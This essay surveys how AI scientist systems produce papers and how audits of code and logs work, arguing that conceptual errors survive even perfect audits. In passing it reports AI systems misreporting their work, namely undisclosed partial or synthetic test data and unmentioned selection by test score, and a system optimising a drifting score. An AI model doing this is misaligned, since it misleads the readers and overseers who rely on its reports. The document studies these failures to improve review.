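# Errors in machine-generated research that code and log inspection cannot reveal

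## How machine-generated research is produced and audited

An AI scientist system is software that uses large language models to carry out most or all of a scientific study. A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text, including computer code. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, interprets the results and drafts a paper. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the lowest cost of such a paper at about $15. Most of these systems work in machine learning, where experiments don't need a laboratory.

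A machine-generated study produces a paper along with code, data, configuration files, outputs and logs, which researchers call its artifacts. Many systems also keep a trace, a step-by-step record of what the system read, wrote, ran and decided. An artifact audit checks whether the artifacts are sound and support what the paper reports. Some researchers want reviewers to start with this audit, or even do nothing else. An audit can catch an invented number or test data that leaked into training, but it can also pass a study whose question or interpretation is wrong, because the code may still run perfectly. Flaws that can remain even when the code is correct are called conceptual errors. Finding them takes conceptual review, which uses knowledge from outside the study to judge whether its question is sensible, whether the study tests that question, and whether the conclusions follow.

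### From a question to a paper

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts software as a research agent if the software, rather than a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of research. An AI scientist system meets that condition at nearly every stage. Kong and colleagues list eight stages, the last of which (posters, slides, videos) comes well after the paper is finished. Only the stages up to the paper matter for an audit, and it helps to divide those stages more finely into question, hypothesis, design, code, runs, selection of results, interpretation and paper. A hypothetical study can show what each one leaves behind.

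The research question usually comes from a person and is recorded as a line in a prompt, such as "Find a way to make small language models more honest."

The system then needs a hypothesis. The AI Scientist, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), keeps an archive of ideas. In one version, each entry holds a title, a summary of the hypothesis, an experimental plan and the system's own scores from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. A literature search removes ideas too close to published work. In the invented study, the winning entry is "humility tuning", which the system scores 8 for interestingness. The plan is to replace a random quarter of the answers in a question-and-answer dataset with "I don't know" and train a model further on the result. This should teach the model that admitting ignorance is acceptable.

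The next step is to design the experiment. A separate component of the system in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) turns an idea into falsifiable hypotheses with datasets, baselines and metrics. The system's components share a folder of files, from idea.md to paper_outline.md. The plan for humility tuning sets aside 1,000 general-knowledge questions for the test and includes a control model, which gets the same training questions with all their answers intact. The plan's only metric is honesty, defined as the share of test questions to which the model replies "I don't know".

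Code and experimental runs leave the most records. For every experiment, the more open-ended version of The AI Scientist stores the script, a description of the plan behind it, any error message, the running time, the performance metrics, another model's critique of the code, and the plots with comments on them. In the invented study, the system writes a training script and an evaluation script. It makes five short runs to choose a learning rate, using separate validation questions, and then six full runs, three for each model. Each full run uses a different random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training.

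A person or a program must then choose which results go forward. In The AI Scientist, a language model reviews the finished experiments at the end of each phase and picks the most promising one as the starting point for the next. The invented system simply keeps the learning rate with the lowest validation loss and reports all six full runs.

Interpretation can be very brief. The AI Scientist takes notes after each experiment in the style of a lab journal, then uses the notes and plots to fill in a conference template section by section. The journal entry for humility tuning reads: "Control 8.0%, treated 31.0%. Hypothesis confirmed." The paper is titled "Humility Tuning Makes Language Models More Honest", and its abstract reports an almost fourfold gain in honesty. Kong and colleagues warn that later stages can amplify an error from an early one. In this case, the line under "metrics", written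 before any code existed, determined the paper's title.

### The steps of an audit

An auditor, who may be a person or another language model, usually begins by comparing the paper with the code. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this static auditing because the auditor doesn't run the code. It lists problems to look for, including hard-coded results, methods described in the paper but missing from the code, modules that the program never calls, and synthetic data labelled as a real dataset. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model that compares the method section with the code several times and decides by majority vote. The standard is lenient. A paper may leave out implementation details, and only a fundamentally different algorithm counts as a mismatch. Humility tuning passes this check because its script replaces a random quarter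 of the answers, exactly as the paper describes.

Then the auditor traces each number to an output. A text search is not enough, because the same value can appear in unrelated places. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, built a checker that collects every entry in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper. For 31.0%, it would find 0.310 in the evaluation output and perhaps also a training loss of 0.310 in the logs. So it scores each entry by the words that its label and file path share with the text around the number. It repeats the search for ten decoys, which are the same claim with a slightly different value (30.8%, 31.2% and so on), and certifies the number only if its score clears a fixed threshold and beats all ten. In one worked example, a paper gave a result as 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the system's files, and the best match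 was a configuration setting.

The same work distinguishes fabricated numbers, which no experiment produced, from misattributed ones, which came from a different run, metric or dataset than the one in the sentence. A number with no source in the files may still be genuine, since the system may have computed it and not saved it.

The next check is for leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model during training or tuning and inflates its score. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, instruct their auditor, a language model, to trace when and how the code opens each dataset and to confirm that test data played no part in training, feature extraction or tuning. They also devised a test for the research systems, in which a random fifth of the test set's labels are flipped without disclosure. A method that has never seen those labels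 should score at most about 80% accuracy, so a score well above that suggests a leak. In the humility study, no test question occurs among the training questions, and the tuning script opened only the validation file.

The auditor also counts runs. A system that tries many variants and reports only the luckiest has inflated its result, even if every reported number is real. Luo and colleagues compare the reported findings with the whole experimental history to find any that were left out. Ding and colleagues say this check requires at least the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them. The humility study's trace shows eleven training runs, the same number listed in the paper's appendix.

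The last step is re-execution, which means running the code again to see whether it gives the same results. Shen and colleagues let their software fix minor problems such as file paths but forbid any change to the method, and each claim is classified as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. They pair this with static auditing because reading the code cannot establish that it produced the reported numbers, and a successful rerun cannot establish that the code implements the method in the paper. Training involves chance, so Meng and colleagues allow a tolerance that depends on how noisy the evaluation is. When humility tuning is rerun, it gives 30.6%, which counts as a match.

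Sometimes the records needed for a step are missing. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore sort claims into supported, drifted (a confirmed mismatch with the evidence) and unverifiable. They insist that a missing record does not by itself prove a mismatch. Every claim in the humility paper about what the system did and what numbers it produced is supported.

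In an audit, the integrity check tests whether the reported work was done and whether the numbers match the records. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask for a paper, its code and its execution logs as one submission. They grade integrity separately from sufficiency, which is whether the work meets a standard set by a scientist in the field. Humility tuning passes the integrity check. Whether it would fail on sufficiency depends on whether the scientist included a condition about the measure.

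### What is wrong with the honesty study

Honesty, in any ordinary sense, is about whether a speaker's statements match their beliefs. The share of "I don't know" replies doesn't reliably measure this, since a program that prints "I don't know" in response to everything would score 100%.

Sorting the saved replies shows that humility tuning has not taught the model to tell which questions it can answer. Averaged over its three runs, the control model declines 80 of the 1,000 test questions, answers 600 correctly and gets 320 wrong. The treated model declines 310, answers 450 correctly and gets 240 wrong. Both models are right on 65.2% of the questions they answer (600/920 for the control and 450/690 for the treated model). Compared with the control, the treated model gives a quarter fewer correct answers and a quarter fewer wrong ones, because the training data rewarded withholding answers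 whether or not they were correct.

False answers fell from 320 to 240, but they would also fall under any rule that stopped the model from answering a quarter of the time. Correct answers fell by 150. If the model could still produce those answers, its claims of ignorance about them are false, and the training made it less honest. Settling this would take another experiment, such as offering the withheld answers as multiple-choice options. The artifacts contain no such run.

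A conceptual error is a flaw in the question, hypothesis, framing, measure or interpretation that remains when the code does exactly what the paper describes. It is easy to confuse with a bug, fabrication or undisclosed selection of results, and small changes to the study show the difference.

If the paper describes a count of outright refusals, but the evaluation script counts any reply that contains "I don't know", including "I don't know the exact year, but probably 1912", that is a bug. If no treated model finished training and the system wrote 31.0% into the draft anyway, that is fabrication. If the system tried four sets of test questions and the paper mentions only the one with the widest gap, that is undisclosed selection. In each case the paper contradicts the record, and a patient auditor can find the discrepancy without holding any opinion about honesty. But even if the script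 counted refusals properly, the runs existed and the paper reported all four sets of questions, the title would still be false.

Conceptual flaws are not always separate from those that inspecting code and logs can reveal. A paper that openly describes tuning on its own test data matches its code, so the flaw is conceptual under this definition, although the usual leakage check would catch it. Luo and colleagues also ask their auditor, who has access to the logs, to judge whether the chosen metrics represent the goals of the study, which is a conceptual question. An auditor might well object to the honesty score on those grounds, but would have to rely on an existing understanding of honesty to do so.

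### What the record holds

The artifacts of the humility study cover its decisions very unevenly.

| Decision | Where an auditor would find it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Tuning logs: lowest validation loss of five runs | Recorded, with a reason |
| Which runs to report | Trace and appendix: all eleven | Recorded, with nothing left out |
| This hypothesis over its rivals | Idea archive, with the system's own marks | Recorded, not justified |
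| Replacing a quarter of the answers, at random | Configuration file | Recorded, not justified |
| "I don't know" replies as the measure of honesty | One line in the plan; evaluation script | Recorded, not justified |
| What "honest" means | No file | Nowhere |
| Leaving right and wrong answers out of the comparison | No file, though the saved replies would allow the count | Nowhere |
| Leaving out a test of whether the model can still produce the answers it withholds | No file | Nowhere |

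The last rows are empty for a simple reason. A system that never considers an alternative has no occasion to log its rejection.

Better logging would help with some of this. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, argue that a list of prompts, tool calls and timestamps is not enough. They want each claim to have its own record, with links to its evidence, to the evaluator that accepted it and to the candidates that the system discarded. They grant that "a trace can faithfully record a bad novelty criterion or a biased benchmark," but answer that the trace at least makes the criterion visible. That helps readers who already doubt the honesty score, because they can find its definition faster in the plan than in a paper that repeatedly uses the word "honesty."

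The record can even make a bad decision look good. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system that judges its output by a single score keeps whatever raises the score, whether or not the score still tracks the original aim. If the humility study ran for another cycle and the system replaced half of the answers, the treated model would decline more questions and the log would show progress. After a few more cycles, the model would decline nearly everything and score close to 100%, with every step on file and every number traceable. The log entries would have the same form if the line under "metrics" defined a good measure of honesty, with a score, a comparison with the previous best, and a decision to continue.

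## Proposals to review code and logs before, or instead of, the paper

The code and logs of a machine-generated study have gaps, but they usually contain far more information than the paper does, and several groups of researchers want reviewers to start with them.

The case for these proposals begins with the effort needed to write and check papers. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise, labour and time, which kept out some bad papers. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that AI has made papers much easier to write without making them comparably easier to check. Someone who doubts a claim still has to find the evidence for it, recover the unstated assumptions and test each step of the reasoning, and the next person who doubts it has to repeat that work.

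*Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI* (Treude, Poskitt and Hoda, 2026) proposes examining artifacts such as code and data during peer review, where the results could affect acceptance. Reviewers would make time for this by commenting less on the prose. Much of their attention now goes to the writing, motivation and missing citations, which they can judge from the manuscript alone and authors can quickly fix with AI. Checking whether the code implements the method is still slow work for an expert. At ICSE, a software engineering conference, a separate track examines artifacts only after the conference has accepted the paper and only if the authors volunteer, and the outcome doesn't affect acceptance. The proposal doesn't cover every paper, since some contributions rest on argument rather than software or data. Treude and colleagues also warn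 that AI can produce tidy, well-documented artifacts as easily as tidy prose, though artifacts have the advantage that a reviewer can run them.

Papers also omit many of the details needed to reproduce their results. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) checked 23 machine-learning papers against 8,921 requirements that experts had written for reproducing them. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements.

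Papers from AI-run studies can omit details that change what a result means. Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory, an AI scientist system, a complete dataset with instructions for loading it. In one run the system tested its method on only part of the data, and in another it generated its own synthetic dataset, but neither paper mentioned this.

They also examined how version 2 of The AI Scientist picks the experiment to carry forward. In sets of five experiments, they reversed the order of the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The system picked that experiment in 49% of 200 trials, but never picked it when the scores were in their original order. A reader who sees only the selected experiment can't tell that the system chose it by its test score.

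### How much logs and code help an auditor

The main experiment behind the case for artifacts also comes from Luo and colleagues. They tested whether a language model could detect four faults:

- choosing benchmarks (standard test datasets) that flatter the method;
- letting test data leak into training;
- misusing metrics, for example by reporting only the favourable one;
- running many experiments and reporting those with the best test results.

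The researchers assembled 200 projects for each fault, half with the fault and half without. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' output, so the researchers inserted them by hand. To create a leak, for instance, they rewrote the code so that the training set included the test set, then changed the logs to match.

The auditor's accuracy was 51%, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed faults and false alarms, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. Accuracy improved most for leakage, from 45.5% to 80%, as one would expect of a fault that consists of a few lines of code.

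Benchmark choice remained difficult to audit. With every file available, the auditor caught 87% of the bad choices but also flagged 42% of the acceptable ones. Half the projects in the set had a badly chosen benchmark, so about a third of its flags were wrong. If only one project in ten had this fault, the same error rates would make about four flags in five wrong. Benchmark choice is probably hard to audit because it requires knowing what the benchmark is supposed to represent, and the code shows only that the system used it.

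None of the four faults concerned the research question or the interpretation of the results. Luo and colleagues set the task themselves, a puzzle in which a hidden rule sorts sequences of coloured shapes. Metric misuse comes closest to what went wrong in the honesty study, but they designed the puzzle's two accuracy measures to be equally justified. Neither was the wrong thing to measure, although a system could choose between them opportunistically. Luo and colleagues ask journals and conferences to require logs and code alongside the paper, and they caution that their methods may miss faults that don't appear in the logs.

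Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, let their auditor run the code as well as read it. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people, in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal parts. Three of the researchers checked the same projects by hand, one person to a project, and found 87 failures. The auditor found 67 of these and another 51 they had missed. It agreed with the researchers more than 80% of the time, but agreement fell to about 45% on average when it had only the report or could read the code without running it.

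Some of the failures were errors of interpretation that the files could expose. One AI-written report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" a proposed mechanism, but even a reviewer who didn't know the field could see a problem, because the mechanism's performance in the saved output was −4.2%.

The humans found 20 problems that the auditor missed. Bai and colleagues describe these as matters of interpretation and scope that require broader context. In their example, however, a score presented as an average over a whole set of tasks came from one task. Tracing numbers to their source can catch this less subtle kind of error. The humans and the auditor worked from the same checklist of yes-or-no items, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal a conceptual flaw that no item covered.

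### Code-first peer review

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, June 2026) proposes that authors in computational fields submit an executable package for review instead of a manuscript. The package would contain the code, the data or a way to get it, a description of the computing environment, the experiment scripts and the methods used for comparison. Authors would also submit a claim manifest, a short structured list that gives each claim, the script that tests it, the metric and the direction in which the metric should move. Chen calls this a vision and a protocol, and has not built the system.

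The journal or conference, not the author, would control the software that handles the package. The software checks that the files are complete, rebuilds the environment and audits the code for problems such as hard-coded outputs. It then runs the experiments, extracts the results, matches each claim to its evidence and writes a manuscript-style summary. Human reviewers receive the summary with reports on the code, the comparisons and the limitations. Authors can't edit the summary, but if they think it is wrong, they can file a structured rebuttal or revise the package or the manifest. The software regenerates the summary after any revision.

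Chen illustrates this with an invented scheduler, a program that manages network traffic. Its authors make three claims. The first is that it reduces delays when traffic comes in bursts. Five runs support this, but only on synthetic traffic, so the software marks the claim "scoped". The second is that it maintains throughput when the network loses data. The software marks this "partial", because one of the comparison methods failed at the highest loss rate and there were only three runs. The third is that it works in real 5G networks. No script tests this, so the software marks it "unsupported", though in an ordinary paper the claim might have appeared in the abstract.

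The honesty study would do well under this system. Its manifest would list the claim that humility tuning makes language models more honest, name the evaluation script, and give the share of "I don't know" replies as the metric, with higher being better. The software would run the script, find roughly 31% against 8%, and mark the claim as supported, perhaps only for general-knowledge questions. Like a good trace, the manifest would make the measure easy to find, but a reviewer would still have to notice what is wrong with it. Chen accepts that code can show how a metric was computed, but not whether a problem is important or a simplified model acceptable.

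### Agent-Native Research Artifacts

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues went further and proposed replacing the paper as the main record of research, even after publication. The new record would be an Agent-Native Research Artifact, a directory of linked files written for AI agents to search, run and extend. Software would generate a paper from the directory, as a "compiled view", when somebody wanted one.

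The directory has four layers. The first holds the scientific logic: the problem, the claims, what would falsify each claim, and the planned experiments. The second holds the code and its settings, with a reason for each setting. The third holds a branching history of the project, including dead ends and changes of direction. The fourth holds raw results and logs. Links between the layers let an agent follow a claim to the experiment that tests it and then to the output. So that researchers don't have to keep these records by hand, a program reads each conversation between the researcher and a coding agent when it ends and files the decisions in the right place.

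This format would improve on the honesty study's record in one respect. Each decision's entry has a field for the alternatives, so readers would easily notice if the field beside "share of 'I don't know' replies" were empty.

Review then has three automated levels. At Level 1, a program checks within seconds that every required field and link target exists. At Level 2, a language model reads the argument and scores it on six dimensions, without running any code or consulting outside sources. It checks, for example, that a causal claim rests on an experiment that isolates the cause, and that a claim of improvement has a baseline. In tests, it caught most planted errors but often rounded its overall score up to a pass. At Level 3, an agent runs small versions of the main experiments to check whether the results go in the same direction as the reported ones. The agent has no access to the reported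 numbers, so it can't copy them.

Human reviewers join in only after that. Liu and colleagues want them to judge significance, novelty, taste, ethical implications and whether the authors have formulated the problem correctly.

Level 2 has software do part of the conceptual review, since its checks include whether the metric fits the claim. But the ban on outside sources makes it harder for the model to object to the honesty score, because that objection depends on what "honesty" ordinarily means. A falsification criterion such as "the treated model does not decline more questions than the control" is specific and testable, but it has the same flaw as the claim.

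The evidence for the format concerns its usefulness to agents. In one test, agents answered questions about research projects with 93.7% accuracy from the new directories and 72.4% from papers and code. In another, their success rate on reproduction work, weighted by difficulty, was 64.4% with the directories and 57.4% without them. Some of this advantage comes from extra information rather than the format, because the directories also drew on experts' reproduction notes and logs of failed attempts that the other agents did not have. On two of five open-ended tasks, the agent with the record of earlier failures did worse than an agent with a conventional write-up. It kept to the ideas in the record, while the other agent found something better. Liu and colleagues did not test whether these reports help human reviewers judge significance or formulation.

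### Claims as executable tests

*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, October 2026) introduced ARATest, which adds tests of individual claims to these directories. Someone, usually an AI agent, translates a claim into a declaration that specifies which quantities to compare, in which cases, and how to treat rounding. Ordinary code then compares the numbers and reports that the claim holds, that the evidence contradicts it, or that the result is inconclusive. This step uses no language model, so the same evidence always produces the same verdict.

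The declaration has to state a claim's limits as well as its content. One paper in their collection claims that one score predicts how well image classifiers handle unfamiliar images, and does so better than a rival score on four named datasets. The rival predicts better on a fifth dataset, but the paper had excluded that dataset, so ARATest reports that the claim holds and notes where it stops holding.

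He and colleagues tried the tool on 243 claims from 33 directories. They obtained a faithful declaration with usable evidence for 54 claims, and ARATest reached a decision on 40. Of these, 32 held and eight did not. Four of the eight violations came from mistakes in the directories, not the original research, and two were small mismatches in the sources. The other two were errors in published papers, which the papers' authors confirmed. In one, the text describes a method as training 8.4 times faster than its rival, but the training times in the paper's table give a ratio of 8.66. A careful reader could easily miss this error, because finding it requires dividing one training time by the other.

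This kind of test did not cover the other 189 claims. He and colleagues assigned 123 of them to other methods of verification and classified 49 as having unresolved meaning, and most of the rest lacked usable evidence. They designed their catalogue of tests around the same 243 claims, so it could cover a smaller share of the claims in new papers. They warn that a declaration can specify the wrong metric or test an easier part of the claim, and that a pass does not certify the claim.

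### Whether experts could read the record

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, favour agent-native artifacts as companions to ordinary reports, but warn that long agent logs may be illegible to experts in the field. If science relied mainly on such logs, the people best able to spot mistakes might be unable to follow the work, which would be especially serious in sensitive areas.

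They propose storing the research in one form and presenting it in another. Software would assemble a paper from the record whenever a scientist asked for one, and save fixed versions at important milestones so that people could discuss the same text. Liu and colleagues have a similar idea, with papers, slides or videos adapted to the reader's expertise.

This makes the record readable, but the expert depends on what the software includes. A generated paper about humility tuning could report that honesty rose from 8% to 31%, and its reader would be no better off than a reader of the original. Chen names misinterpretation by AI as a main risk of generated summaries and wants every substantial empirical statement in them linked to its evidence. The expert could use such a link to confirm the 31% figure, but not to confirm that it measures honesty.

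Ma proposes that people inspect a "blueprint", a diagram of a study's argument that is shorter than a log. It has separate boxes for claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, with arrows to show what supports what. A reviewer can attach an objection to a single box. In the honesty study, the assumption that refusals measure honesty would ideally have its own box, where anyone could dispute it. Ma concedes that an AI system can generate a plausible blueprint as easily as plausible prose, and that a poor blueprint can hide the difficult part of an argument inside one large box.

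### What the artifacts would replace

Reviewing code "instead of" the paper can mean at least three things. Scientists might submit and keep code and logs in place of a manuscript. Audits might replace human reading, so that people no longer compare tables with claims or work through the code. Or audits might replace conceptual judgement, so that nobody asks whether the question was sensible and the conclusion follows. These proposals are separate, since a journal could abolish manuscripts and still have experts spend days thinking about each package of files.

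Titles such as *Review the Code, Not the Story* and *The Last Human-Written Paper* are bolder than the proposals beneath them.

| Source | The manuscript | Human reading | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Stays, with logs and code alongside | A language model looks for four faults | Question and interpretation not tested |
| Bai and colleagues | Stays, bundled with code and data | Software runs code and checks outputs | People judge novelty, contribution and framing |
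| Treude and colleagues | Stays, with artifacts as primary evidence where claims depend on them | People examine artifacts, perhaps with AI help later | Depends on human expertise |
| Ma | Stays, with a blueprint beside it | People and AI systems share the checking | Reviewers decide; novelty and significance lie outside the proposal |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Stays, perhaps generated on demand | Experts need a readable version for oversight | Human oversight continues |
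| Chen | Goes during review; may return at publication | Reviewers read a generated package | People judge novelty and significance and make the decision |
| Liu and colleagues | Becomes a view generated from the record | Software checks structure, argument and results first | People judge significance, novelty, taste and formulation |
| He and colleagues | Starts from Liu and colleagues' format | Code decides the claims it can express | The user decides whether a violation is a real defect |

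Only Chen, and Liu and colleagues, would replace the manuscript as the main object of review, and Chen would still let authors publish an ordinary article afterwards. Support for automating some of the reading is much wider, and the error of giving 8.4 instead of 8.66 is a good argument for it. None of these authors claims that an audit can replace conceptual judgement.

The proposals most often leave people to judge novelty and significance, but a study can have both and still be conceptually unsound. Humility tuning could be novel, since the literature search found nothing too close to it, and a cheap way to make models honest would be significant. A reviewer asked to judge only those two qualities could approve the study.

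The proposals are less clear about who should check that a measure fits its claim. Bai and colleagues leave framing to people, and Chen leaves people to decide whether a simplified model is acceptable. Ma treats whether a method suits its question as part of validity, which people and AI systems would check together. Liu and colleagues ask human reviewers to consider how the problem is formulated, but only after the Level 2 auditor has compared the metric with the claim. If that auditor reports that "I don't know" replies are a suitable measure of honesty, a reviewer who trusts the report has little reason to check the measure.

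## Why correct execution does not make a conclusion true

Auditors miss some conceptual errors through carelessness or by relying too heavily on someone else's report. Other conceptual errors are impossible to detect from the artifacts alone, however good the auditor is.

### Two worlds and one set of files

Suppose a study's claim is true in one possible state of the world and false in another, and both states would have produced exactly the same study artifacts. An auditor who looks only at those artifacts has the same evidence in either state, so always giving the same verdict means being wrong in one of them. Guessing at random doesn't remove the risk. An auditor who answers "true" with probability p is wrong with probability 1 − p if the claim is true and with probability p if it is false, and these two probabilities always add up to 1. The auditor can avoid the risk only by giving no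 verdict.

The argument doesn't depend on the auditor's method, so a more skilled auditor or a hundred reruns would not change the result. New evidence could change it if that evidence differed between the two worlds.

Genuine files are enough to establish many claims about the run itself. If they show 310 refusals, the evaluation script counted 310. Claims about things outside the files, such as patients or what a model knows, can still be false. In the honesty study, the saved replies would be the same whether the treated model could still produce the answers it withheld or had lost them in training. If the system also saved the trained model, an auditor could question it further, but that would be a new experiment.

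The argument matters when the second world is an ordinary possibility. A sceptic can always invent a second world, such as one in which every instrument is faulty, but that is no reason to reject a study.

### Which kidney-stone treatment is better

*Causal Confirmation Measures* uses the example of a real dataset on 700 patients that compares two treatments for kidney stones. Treatment A is open surgery. Treatment B, percutaneous nephrolithotomy, removes the stone through a small puncture in the back.

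| Successes / patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81/87 (93.1%) | 234/270 (86.7%) |
| Large stones | 192/263 (73.0%) | 55/80 (68.8%) |
| All stones | 273/350 (78.0%) | 289/350 (82.6%) |

Treatment A succeeded more often than B for small stones and for large ones, yet B succeeded more often overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The reversal occurred because three quarters of the patients given A had large stones, against less than a quarter of those given B, and large stones are harder to clear with either treatment. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* reports that the success rate differed by 16 percentage points between small and large stones, but by only 5 between the treatments.

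Suppose two AI scientist systems receive this file and the question "Which treatment is better?" One pools all the patients and reports the bottom row. The other compares the treatments within each stone size, then averages the results using the share of small stones (357 of 700, or 51%) and large stones (49%) among all the patients:

- Treatment A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833
- Treatment B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

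The second system presents these as the expected success rates if all 700 patients had received A or all had received B. A is now ahead by 5.4 percentage points, whereas B was ahead by 4.6 in the pooled calculation.

An audit would pass both studies. Each script does what its paper describes, every number has a source, and a rerun reproduces the figures exactly. But one paper recommends B and the other A.

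Which paper is right depends on what the "size" column means. If it gives the size of the stone before treatment, and doctors tended to choose treatment A for large stones, then size is a confounder because it affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. In that case, A got the harder cases, so the fair comparison is between patients with stones of similar size, and A is better.

Now suppose the stones are all much alike at first and doctors assign the treatments at random. The column gives the size of what remains a few days later. Treatment B has reduced the stone to small fragments, which are easier to clear, in 270 of 350 patients, and A in only 87. Size is now a mediator, a step by which the treatment produces its effect. Comparing patients with fragments of the same size would hide the main benefit of B, so the pooled comparison is right and B is better.

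The file could contain the same 700 rows whether a variable in it is a confounder or a mediator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the general result that any data a confounder model generates could also have come from a mediator model, so statistics alone cannot distinguish the two. *Causal inference* describes a textbook example that presents the same drug study results twice, with one column labeled gender the first time and blood pressure after treatment the second, and the correct interpretation changes with the label.

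Recording when the stones were measured can distinguish between these two possibilities, but timing alone doesn't always show whether the pooled data are right. A note that says "size on admission" would rule out the possibility that the recorded sizes were those of fragments left by the treatment, because a treatment can't affect an earlier measurement. But Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, shows that there are structures in which the third variable comes before the treatment and the pooled data still give the right answer.

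As an example of such a structure, suppose that a kidney stone's true size does not affect the outcome but its hardness does, and that hard stones look larger on a scan. Two clinics see equally hard stones. One mostly uses treatment A and has an old scanner that makes every stone look larger, while the other mostly uses treatment B and has an accurate scanner. A stone that looks large at the second clinic is probably hard, but at the first it may look large only because of the scanner. Among the "large" stones, B's patients therefore have harder stones on average, and B looks worse than it is. Among the "small" stones, A's patients have softer stones on average, because their stones looked small even on the old scanner, and A looks better than it is. Splitting the data by apparent size creates a bias that the pooled comparison did not have.

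Pearl's rule for these cases, the back-door criterion, uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Any route between treatment and outcome that includes an arrow into the treatment can produce a misleading association. Splitting the patients by a third variable gives the right answer if the treatment doesn't affect that variable and the split leaves every such route blocked. When doctors choose the treatment by size, the route runs from the treatment back to size and on to the outcome, and splitting by size blocks it. With the two scanners, the route passes through recorded size. Clinic and hardness both affect recorded size, so it blocks the route until somebody splits the data by it. The rule works once somebody supplies the diagram, but Pearl notes that all these structures can generate the same data. Choosing between them takes someone who knows how the doctors chose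 treatments and what the scanners measured.

### What a successful rerun establishes

The kidney-stone file has a size column. If nobody had recorded size, B would look better, and nobody could find the problem by inspecting the artifacts. Leek and Peng (2015), in *Reproducible Research Can Still Be Wrong*, list confounding from omitted variables, poor study design and missing data among the flaws that a reproducible analysis can have. They call an analysis reproducible if other people can recompute its results from the same data and code, which is all that rerunning the code tests. Replicability is the chance that an independent experiment on the same question will give a consistent result.

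Leek and Peng compare a bad analysis to a disease. Sharing data and code helps referees diagnose it sooner, but by then the analysis is already done, and many referees lack the training or time to recognise the problem. Leek and Peng would rather prevent bad analyses by training more analysts and finding out which methods work reliably when people with only basic training use them. Peng (2013), in *Evidence-based Data Analysis*, had objected that a reproducibility requirement takes effect only after publication. An audit during peer review would come earlier, but still after the study.

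*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) divides any check into the claim, the artifact that somebody runs to test it, and the verdict. A reliable tool ensures that the verdict is correct for the artifact, but not that the artifact tests the claim. The same problem exists in mathematics, where a proof checker can accept a proof of a statement that differs from the author's theorem. The paper's statistical system runs each analysis in both Python and R and compares the results number by number. If the results match, the calculation is right for those data and that plan, but the plan may still be the wrong analysis. With the kidney-stone data, Python and R would both show that B is better in the pooled comparison and that A is better in the other one.

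Engineers who simulate physical systems have long distinguished verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks that the equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose. Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that engineers can verify programs with a high degree of confidence, but that validation is the main obstacle to reliable predictions.

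In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) thought that the terms "verification" and "validation" overstated what could be shown about the models governments use for decisions such as where to bury nuclear waste. They used "verify" strictly, to mean showing that a statement is true. This is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing from outside can interfere. Their example is a writer who sincerely promises to stay at home and work if it rains. It rains, but the writer is out because of a death in the family, since the promise did not allow for everything that could happen.

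An algorithm inside a groundwater model may be closed in this sense, and then a programmer can verify it. The model as a whole is open because it depends on rock properties that geologists have measured in only a few places. Oreskes and colleagues would allow the weaker word "valid" for a model that is consistent and has no known flaws. They would apply it to a general computer program but not to the program's results for a particular site. An artifact audit can establish something close to validity in this limited sense.

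A model can match observations and still be wrong, because several different models can fit the same measurements and two mistaken assumptions can cancel out. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater studies that compared earlier predictions with what later happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, although their builders had tuned several of them to past data.

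A related difficulty, which philosophers often call the Duhem problem after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, arises when a prediction fails. A hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary hypotheses about the instruments, the data and the conditions, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the whole set is wrong. An audit can rule out some of the possible errors. If humility tuning had not raised the honesty score, for example, an auditor could have ruled out a bug in the training script. But the score did rise, and that result depends on the assumption that refusals measure honesty just as much as a failure would have.

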